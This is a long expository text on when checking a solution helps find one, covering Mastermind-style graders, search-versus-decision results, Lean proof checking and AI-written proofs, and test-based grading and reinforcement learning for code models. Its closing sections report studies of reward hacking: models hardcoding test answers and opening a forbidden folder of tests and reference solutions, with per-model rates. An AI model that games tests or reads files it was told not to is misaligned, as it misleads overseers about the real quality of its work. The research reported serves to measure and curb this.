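This is a version of the board game Mastermind, in which one player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) calls it *black-peg* Mastermind, because the reply gives only the number of correct positions, as a total score does. The original game also reports how many pegs are the right colour but in the wrong place. It has 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 possible codes, and Donald Knuth showed that five guesses always suffice, as *Learning Multiple Secrets in Mastermind* (2024) recounts.

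Good players of black-peg Mastermind change many positions at once. The strategy in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) begins with guesses of a single colour. On the test, this would mean handing in all As, then all Bs and so on, to learn how often each letter occurs in the key. No strategy can guarantee finding the key in fewer than 15 submissions. There are 4<sup>40</sup> = 2<sup>80</sup> possible keys, but a score can take only 41 values, so 14 submissions can produce at most 41<sup>14</sup> (about 2<sup>75</sup>) different series of scores, too few to distinguish all the keys.

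Other kinds of reply would change the count again.

| What the grader returns | Submissions that always suffice to find the key |
|---|---|
| whether all 40 answers are right | about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| whether the answers filled in so far are all right | 120 |
| the total score | 81 |
| a mark for each question | 3 |

If the grader marks each question separately, the searcher needs only three submissions (all As, all Bs and all Cs), because any question still unsolved must be a D. One of Wei's conditions for easy verification is that the grader can rank solutions. On this test, ranking reduces the search from 10<sup>24</sup> submissions to 81.

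Detailed marks help only if they give the searcher new information it can use. A grader for satisfiability could return the number of clauses that an assignment satisfies, but the searcher can already compute that number from the formula. The count is also harder to exploit than a test score, because changing one variable may satisfy one clause and falsify another, while each answer on the test adds to the total separately.

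The number of attempts matters as much as the detail of each reply. If an examination accepts one paper from each candidate and returns only a total, no candidate can work out the key alone. But the 81 submissions above can all be planned in advance, so 81 candidates could each hand in one, pool their scores, and recover the key for anyone who sat the same test later. Students who can resubmit code to a test suite without limit can search in a similar way. Setting new questions each time would defeat the method, because the searcher has memorized a list of letters without learning any of the subject.

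### Knowing that a solution exists without being able to find it

The method can fail when fixing part of a solution leaves a question that the oracle does not answer. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) notes that search reduces to decision whenever a problem is *disjunctively self-reducible*, meaning that the answer for an input is yes exactly when it is yes for at least one of several smaller inputs.

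In factoring, whether yes-or-no answers reveal the solution depends on the question. Computers can quickly tell whether a number has any factors besides 1 and itself, but the answer does not help find them. Levin's lecture notes, *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), give a question that does help, which is whether the number has a factor between 2 and some bound. For example, the smaller factor of 8,051 must lie between 2 and 89. The searcher first asks whether there is a factor up to 45. The answer is no, so the searcher asks about 67 and keeps halving the remaining range, finding 83 after seven questions. RSA-896 would take at most 448 questions.

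Valiant (1976), in *Relative complexity of checking and evaluating*, appears to have been the first to show that finding can be hard where deciding is trivial. He assumed that P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, which means that some problem in NP ∩ coNP has no quick algorithm. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that have short, quickly checkable evidence for the answer, whether it is yes or no. One example is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 82. The factorisation 83 × 97 shows that it does not, since both numbers are prime. Valiant's assumption is true if factoring is hard.

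The corresponding search task is to produce the evidence that settles such a question. Evidence always exists, so an oracle that decides whether it exists would always answer yes and would not help find it. A program that found the evidence quickly would also answer the original question quickly, which the assumption rules out.

Borodin and Demers extended the idea to satisfiability in the same year. They showed that, under the same assumption, there is a set of formulas that a program can quickly recognise as satisfiable, although no quick program finds satisfying assignments for all of them (as stated in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton, 2012). Factoring again illustrates this. For any number N that is not prime, we can write a formula for "p × q = N, with p and q both greater than 1". A quick test for primes shows that the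 formula has a solution, but finding one means factoring N.

This does not contradict the self-reducibility of satisfiability. If the searcher fixes the first binary digit of p, the new formula has a solution only if some factor begins with that digit. The primality test cannot decide whether it does, and an oracle that could would have to handle formulas outside the special set.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues used the result to study voting. Under the same assumption, they constructed election systems in which a computer can quickly tell whether a single strategic voter could make a given candidate win, but cannot always quickly find the vote that would do it. For some other ways of influencing an election, such as deleting a limited number of voters, search reduces to decision, because someone can delete one voter and check whether the remaining deletions could still succeed. Hemaspaandra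 grants that the election systems in the hard cases are probably not very natural, though the kinds of manipulation are standard.

### When no choice of witness helps

Valiant's example depends on requiring an inconvenient kind of witness. Evidence exists for every input, so a different verifier for the same problem could accept every input without seeing any evidence. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) looked for an example that would hold for every choice of verifier. They studied *languages*. A language is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes, and it can have many verifiers, each with its own kind of witness. Under an assumption about very long computations, they constructed a language in NP for which no quick program can find witnesses of any kind, even if it can ask an oracle which inputs are in the language.

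The assumption is that EE ≠ NEE. EE is the class of problems that an ordinary program can decide within 2<sup>c·2<sup>n</sup></sup> steps for some constant c, and NEE is the class whose yes answers such a program can check within that time, given a witness. The assumption means that some problems are harder to solve than to check even with doubly exponential time. For scale, 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10. EE ≠ NEE implies P ≠ NP, but Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether P ≠ NP would be enough for their theorem. They considered EE ≠ NEE a natural assumption, while Hemaspaandra calls it "extremely strong".

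Their proof starts with a problem that is in NEE but not in EE. They pad each input of length k with zeros to length 2<sup>2<sup>k</sup></sup>. Time that was doubly exponential in the old length is only polynomial in the new one, so the padded problem is in NP but not in P. Correctly padded inputs are also extremely rare. Their lengths are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and there are only 30 of them up to length 65,536.

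Suppose some quick program could find witnesses for the padded problem by questioning an oracle. Bellare and Goldwasser show how to run that program without the oracle:

1. When the program asks about a string of the wrong form, answer no.
2. When it asks about a string of the right form, continue with two copies of the program, one that receives a yes and one that receives a no.
3. When all the copies have finished, use the verifier to check whether any of them has produced a witness.

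One copy receives only correct replies, so it finds a witness if one exists. The number of strings of the right form grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, so the number of copies stays polynomial. The procedure would therefore decide the padded problem in polynomial time, but that problem is not in P, so no such witness-finding program can exist.

The oracle doesn't help here because a searcher can try every possible set of replies with little computation. Doing the same with the 100 replies about a satisfiability formula might require 2<sup>100</sup> copies.

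An example of this kind must lie outside P and cannot be NP-complete. An oracle for an NP-complete problem always leads to a witness, because the translation to satisfiability and back works for any verifier. The padded language is an artificial example.

### Quadratic residuosity, a natural candidate

Bellare and Goldwasser's candidate for a natural example comes from number theory. A number x is a *quadratic residue* modulo N if some square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by N. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) gives the example N = 7. The squares of 1 to 6 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 1, 2 and 4 are quadratic residues and 3, 5 and 6 are not. The decision problem is to determine whether x has a square root modulo N, and the obvious search problem is to find one. Checking a proposed root takes one multiplication and one division.

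Finding square roots modulo N is about as hard as factoring N. For example, if N = 8,051, then 7 and 90 are both square roots of 49 modulo N, because 7<sup>2</sup> = 49 and 90<sup>2</sup> = 8,100 = 8,051 + 49. The difference and sum of the two roots, 83 and 97, are the factors of N. Someone with a program for finding these square roots could therefore factor N by squaring random numbers until the program returned a root other than the starting number or its negative. If N has two prime factors, each attempt works about half the time.

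An oracle that only decides whether x has a root seems to reveal much less. Halving the range would require knowing whether x has a root below some bound, and the oracle does not answer that question. Bellare and Goldwasser knew of no way to use its replies to factor N.

They asked whether someone whose only special ability is deciding whether numbers are squares modulo N could convince a doubter of the answer for a given number x. The persuader can do so if x is not a square. The doubter picks a random r, secretly flips a coin to choose between r<sup>2</sup> and x × r<sup>2</sup>, and sends the chosen value reduced modulo N. Only the first is a square, so the persuader can tell which one the doubter sent. If x were a square, both would look alike and the persuader would have to guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

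Persuading the doubter that x *is* a square is harder, and every general method that Bellare and Goldwasser knew required the ability to factor N. They did find a method for when N has a fixed number of distinct odd prime factors, such as an RSA number, which has two. For an RSA number, the numbers modulo N that are not multiples of either prime fall into four classes of equal size, one of which contains the squares. The persuader presents a number from each of the other three classes and uses the coin-flipping test to show that x belongs to none of them. The doubter learns that x has a square root without seeing one. With k prime factors there are 2<sup>k</sup> classes, so the method becomes too slow as k grows.

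## Formal proof: from checking proofs to finding them

A mathematical proof is supposed to convince even readers who don't trust its author. Since the late 1960s, mathematicians have been able to write proofs in computer languages strict enough for a program, called a *proof assistant*, to check every step. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean. It dates from 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026), and its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems.

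### What a proof assistant checks

Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem even_add_even (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) : m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm]
  rw [hn]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if m is twice a and n is twice b, then m + n is twice a + b. The other three lines are the proof, in which "rw" is short for "rewrite".

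| Line | Equation left to prove | Why the step is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| start | m + n = 2 × (a + b) | |
| rw [hm] | 2 × a + n = 2 × (a + b) | by assumption hm, m equals 2 × a |
| rw [hn] | 2 × a + 2 × b = 2 × (a + b) | by assumption hn, n equals 2 × b |
| rw [Nat.mul_add] | none | multiplying out the bracket makes the two sides identical |

Lean expands these lines into a more explicit proof, and a small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules. Without the last line, Lean would report that an equation remained unproved. If the theorem were changed to the false claim m + n = 2 × (a × b), the last line would fail because the bracket would contain no sum to multiply out.

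Lean also has commands that search for short proofs. One of them, grind, can solve systems of linear inequalities, as an example on Lean's website shows. The kernel checks every proof grind finds, so users have to trust only the kernel, and a mistake in grind should do no harm.

The kernel is a program, and in 2026 AI agents found bugs in it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, reports that it now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several different programs. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it accepts only proofs consistent with standard set theory. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people wondered whether AI agents would exploit a kernel bug instead of proving a theorem. He has not yet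 seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

### No program can decide what is provable

A kernel can check whether a given text proves a statement, but not whether the statement has a proof. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can answer the second question for every statement.

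Turing began with the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose some predictor could always answer it. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses the predictor to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so no such predictor can exist.

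No program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. If a program stops, a record of its run proves that it stops. If it never stops, a system that proves only true statements contains no proof that it stops. A program that could decide provability could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

A computer can still find proofs by brute force, going through every text in order of length and running the kernel on each one. If the statement has a proof, the computer will eventually reach it, but if not, the search will go on forever. An exhaustive Sudoku search ends because there are only finitely many ways to fill the grid, but proofs have no maximum length, and no formula can give a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof. If one could, we could check every text up to that limit and so decide whether the statement was provable.

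An algorithm can check whether a formal proof is correct, but no algorithm, however slow, can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Unlike most of the results about satisfiability, this one does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

### Gödel's letter

In March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a version of the problem that a computer can always solve, which is to decide whether a given statement F has a proof of a given length n. The computer can check every text of that length, but with 100 different symbols there are 10<sup>2000</sup> texts of 1,000 characters.

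Gödel asked how much faster the best possible machine could be. He wrote φ(n) for the number of steps it would need on the hardest statement. If φ(n) grew only in proportion to n, or even n<sup>2</sup>, he thought machines could entirely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

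Von Neumann was seriously ill and died the following year, and historians know of no reply. In modern terms, Gödel's problem is NP-complete, so φ(n) stays below some fixed power of n if and only if P = NP. Gödel came close to stating the P versus NP question about 15 years before Cook and Levin.

### How machines came to find proofs

For about half a century after the first proof assistants, people found nearly all the important proofs and computers at most checked them. Exceptions included the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which a program proved in 1996. Thomas Hales's work on the densest way to stack spheres was more typical. He announced a proof in 1998, and the referees eventually reported that they were 99% certain of it. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that computers could check, which took until 2014. Writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very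 recently, as Cook puts it in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026).

This history counts against any simple version of the claim that if a machine can grade a task, it can also do it. Mathematicians had an excellent automatic grader for decades, and Levin showed in the 1970s how to turn any such grader into a search. But they lacked a good source of candidate proofs until language models provided one.

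In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that AlphaProof was designed around Lean from the start. A result on a research problem followed on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that a check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result, which settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems.

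A checker helps such systems by filtering their attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts it has a 95% chance of producing at least one, but a person would have to find the roughly three correct proofs among them. Lean can find them automatically. AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom, translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof while a separate checker verifies every step. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that AxiomProver has sometimes solved an open research problem in about 24 hours without help.

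The filter can also work on unfinished proofs. Lean rejects an illegal step immediately and shows what remains to be proved. Unlike the satisfiability oracle, which showed whether a partly completed assignment could be finished, Lean does not show whether the remainder can be proved, and by Church and Turing's theorem no program could always do so. A legal step may not lead to a proof, so the model still has to be good at choosing which steps to try.

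Developers can also use Lean's verdicts as the scores in reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof. Training then needs no answer key or human marker, and the model can practise on problems that nobody has solved. Unlike Perelman's nonsense essay, which earned a good grade, a nonsense proof can pass only if it exploits a bug in the kernel or someone has stated the problem wrongly.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

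On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

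About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned in the release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without it "could have issues". The day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

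None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence for the value of formal proof, because the three shared a single error and more than half of all manuscripts had no Lean code either. A better reason to trust formal proofs is that Lean's kernel would reject any argument that depended on a wrong sign.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel checks a proof of the statement someone typed, which may not be the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In words, it is the claim that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is 3 or more.

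This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code also required n ≤ 2, no number could meet both conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a theorem that covers no cases.

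An expert can read two lines of code at a glance, but some statements need thousands of lines. The Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, takes more than 10,000 lines to state because Mathlib does not yet contain the concepts it uses. Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because an error in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

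OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 theorems, but by Xena's count the code for about 38 of them does not attempt to state the main result. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code covered the conjecture itself.

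No exact checker can compare the formal statement with the intended one, because the intended one is in someone's head or in ordinary prose. Other language models can attempt the comparison. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious errors. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta had reported 56% of the target statements as formalised and concluded that none of them was accurate.

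### Whether Lean has checked the written proof

A formal statement can be right even when the formal proof differs from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, therefore argue that a successful check in Lean shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

They demonstrate this with the claim that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Anyone who took the successful check as approval of the original argument would have been wrong.

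These systems translate a written proof by having the model revise its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the written one. When the written proof contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the Lean result is weaker. Another bound differs in both its content and its method of proof. They claim only that Lean has not checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

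They also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines k as the smallest number for which some equation has no whole-number solution. If the equation has a whole-number solution for every number, k does not exist, and a faithful translator should stop. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code would set k to 0 without warning, and Lean would accept theorems about it. Telling in general whether such a k exists is even harder than telling whether a program stops. This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, though one could still be reliable on the texts that mathematicians actually write.

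The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions their paper and agrees that Lean might verify a different theorem from the one intended. He thinks Lean has a good track record but is now in "uncharted territory". He expects people to read the proofs, repair them where necessary and write clearer versions, all of which will take time.

Aaronson was much less patient when the proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared in November. He wrote that the Lean code certified them well beyond what journals normally demand. He scorned people who would declare the proofs fallacious because the Lean code "deviates slightly" from the written version. He did not name Bastounis and colleagues, and they had not called any proof fallacious. Their position is compatible with his on the main point, that a Lean proof establishes the theorem it states. They differ over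 how much it matters if the accompanying paper contains a different argument, which depends on what people want the paper for.

### What else mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn ideas they can use elsewhere. In September 2026, a declaration initiated by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, described solving problems as a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. On this view, even a perfect proof checker checks only part of what makes a proof good. A correct proof that nobody can follow is useful to someone who needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it teaches mathematicians little.

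In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support using AI for formal proof but give several examples of correct code with little lasting value. In February the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results by Maryna Viazovska on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The mathematicians already working on that project found it easier to discard the code and write their own, still with plenty of help from AI. Anthropic's Claude later formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. He praised the achievement and carried on with his own formalisation of a more modern proof.

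People can still work out what an AI-written proof means. Lech Mazur used an AI tool to obtain a proof of Sendov's conjecture, which is about the roots of polynomials. In August the mathematician Terence Tao published what he called a "digestion" of that proof. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), Gasarch hopes that mathematicians will follow Tao's example. He worries that they will behave like students who have ChatGPT do their homework and then don't read it carefully enough to learn anything. He suggests that future papers might need both a proof and a proof that the author has read it. AI may also help explain proofs. When Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of one of OpenAI's manuscripts, it produced one.

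A proof of P = NP would not guarantee understanding either, since a fast algorithm for finding proofs could return ones that the kernel accepts but nobody can follow. It would still let us find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. When the Millennium Prizes were announced in 2000, Fortnow and his colleagues joked that whoever proved P = NP would collect all seven by using it to solve the other six.

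In 2022 Fortnow predicted that machine learning was leading to "Optiland", a world with the benefits of P = NP in which encryption still works. He thought then that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He is running out of practical problems that would need P = NP, and he asks his readers what it would let them do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means.

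## Programming exercises marked by tests

A proof assistant can also check a program, if someone writes a proof that the program does what it should, as Claude did for con-leche. Programming courses seldom ask students for such a proof. Instead, teachers choose some inputs, run the student's program on them and compare the results with the right answers. They have been able to automate this since the late 1950s.

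Jack Hollingsworth of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described an early automatic grader in 1960. The blog post *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021) explains how it worked. The grader loaded a student's program from punched cards into an IBM 650 computer, supplied the input, ran the program and compared the output with the expected value. If they differed, it stopped and punched a card identifying the error. The first twenty programs took five minutes. Hollingsworth estimated that the grader needed an eighth of the computer time of the old method and probably less than a third of the staff time. He believed his students learned at least as well as before.

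*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a C programming course at Purdue University in which students work on a university server. When a student enters the command to build a program, the server also runs the program against hidden tests and returns detailed feedback. Students know what each test covers but cannot read the tests.

### A wrong program that passes

Suppose the exercise is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. A student hands in this Python program, which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4.

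```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The teacher has written three tests.

| Year | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | False | False |
| 2024 | True | True |
| 2000 | True | True |

A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year can get full marks, but it is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year. It makes this mistake for three years in every 400, so a hundred test years picked at random would miss it 47% of the time. A teacher who thought of the exception could catch the mistake by adding 1900 to the tests.

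Another student could pass by storing the answers.

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

This program also passes the extra test for 1900, but it fails for 2028. Hiding the tests makes this trick harder.

Tests sample a program's behaviour, so passing them does not prove that the program is correct. A teacher could test every year from 1 to 9999, which would make the grader exact for that range. But a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, far too many to try. The grader also needs a time limit, in case a student's program never stops.

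Tests can also fail correct work. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes exercises at Bar-Ilan University where the tests give points only for output that exactly matches the expected output. A program with the right logic can score zero there for printing its answer in the wrong format.

### From grader to producer

A test suite is a kind of answer key, and the software that runs it need not be able to program. It can still help a search. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

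1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

With p = 1% and N = 300, this gives 95%, as in the earlier example about proofs. Unlike Lean, a test suite may also accept some wrong attempts.

Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the tests pass every right program and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the 100 right programs pass, and so do 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted programs are right. Making more attempts doesn't improve this share. In 300 attempts, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one program passes, but the first one to pass is still wrong about half the time.

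The share depends heavily on how hard the task is for whoever is attempting it.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Share of passing programs that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern with language models and tests written by people. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more likely on the harder tasks that remained. If a wrong program that passes does some damage, such as putting a hidden bug into use, extra attempts soon bring diminishing returns and eventually do more harm than good. A weak model therefore can't match a strong one just by trying more often, unless the tests are good enough to filter out its mistakes.

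The formula also applies to one task at a time. A collection of tasks usually includes some that a model nearly always solves and some that it almost never solves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that these wide differences explain why the share of tasks with at least one right attempt grows roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. Each further gain therefore takes many more attempts than the last.

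### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A search of this kind starts from scratch on every new task. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses an automatic checker to change the model itself, so that success on one task can help with others. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how developers set this up for models that repair software. The training goes roughly like this:

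1. Developers take a real software project as it stood before a programmer fixed a known problem. They give the model the code and a description of the problem, and they hold back tests that fail before the fix and pass after it.
2. The model makes several attempts at a fix.
3. A computer runs the hidden tests on each attempt and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
4. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
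5. The process repeats with other tasks.

For example, if two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with this average, so a pass counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25 before some rescaling. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

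A programming exercise may have only a few tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models trained for 500 steps on hard contest problems with at most ten test checks each. A wrong program that passes those checks earns the same reward for correctness as a right one, so training reinforces it just as strongly.

After training, the model can attempt tasks that have no tests. Kim describes such training as a search for a policy, meaning a general way of producing solutions, and contrasts it with AlphaEvolve, which searches for a solution to one problem. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores the results, and the system bases further changes on the best versions. Wei remarks that this would count as overfitting in ordinary machine learning, because the system need not do well on any other problem.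 That does not matter to someone who only wants that one problem solved.

### The verifier's law and programming

Tests satisfy most of the five conditions in the verifier's law, which Wei published in July 2025. People largely agree on what the right outputs are, a test suite often runs in seconds, and many computers can run it at once. A grader can rank programs by the share of tests they pass. The fifth condition, that the verdict should correlate closely with quality, is harder to meet.

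Wei's examples show that programming tasks vary in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly check that the site works. That check would not show whether the site stores passwords safely. With some data-processing programs, following someone else's code takes as long as writing it. Tests make such tasks easier to check. Wei's hardest cases are those where checking takes longer than producing the work. Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose but years to evaluate.

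Programming contests fit the law well, because a contestant only has to pass the judges' tests. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the open-ended division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

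The International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, provides a rough measure of how much training and search each contribute to a model's score. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a fairly small model scored 130 points on the 2025 problems before specialised training and 291 afterwards. The training combined reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions. When the model could also generate, evaluate and revise many programs for each problem, it scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. A larger system, working under the same time and submission limits as the contestants, scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

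Progress on repairing and extending real software has also been fast, but it is harder to interpret. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 such tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests check for details that the instructions never mention, while others accept incomplete work. On that estimate, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, equal to at least about a tenth of the whole set. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

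Mistakes in tests can make models look worse as well as better. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects that researchers found in their own graders. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had initially blamed the model.

Even a good test suite checks only part of what programmers want from code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, without knowing which changes were AI-written, and rejected about a third of the human-written ones. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the reviewers would still have rejected roughly half of the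 AI-written changes that passed. Some of the AI-written changes were badly written, some broke other code and some did not fix the problem. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and today's models are much stronger. METR also gave the models no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer usually could.

### Gaming the tests

Models sometimes pass tests in ways the task's designers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One example is the program that stored the answers for 2000 and 2024. The program that got 1900 wrong also passed, but its error was an ordinary mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tries to separate these cases by counting a program as reward hacking if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them.

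Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured another kind of shortcut. For each of 89 computing tasks, they left the tests and a reference solution in a folder with a note saying that nobody should explore it. Monitoring software recorded any access. With no other warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of its runs and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the instructions forbade reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of runs. Across the models, rates were higher on harder tasks.

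Models that opened the files did not always hide it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests and matched its solution to them, then disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them.

The rate of reward hacking varies greatly with the situation. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written instructions and a model can pass only by violating the instructions. The models did so on 78% to 100% of tasks. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, the same models gamed at most 2% of tasks. The original *EvilGenie* study (2025) found that three older coding agents rarely stored test answers in their programs when the problem was clear, but did so on 22% to 44% of ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some solutions that could reasonably count as correct. Bad tests therefore seem to encourage gaming as well as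 misgrade honest work.

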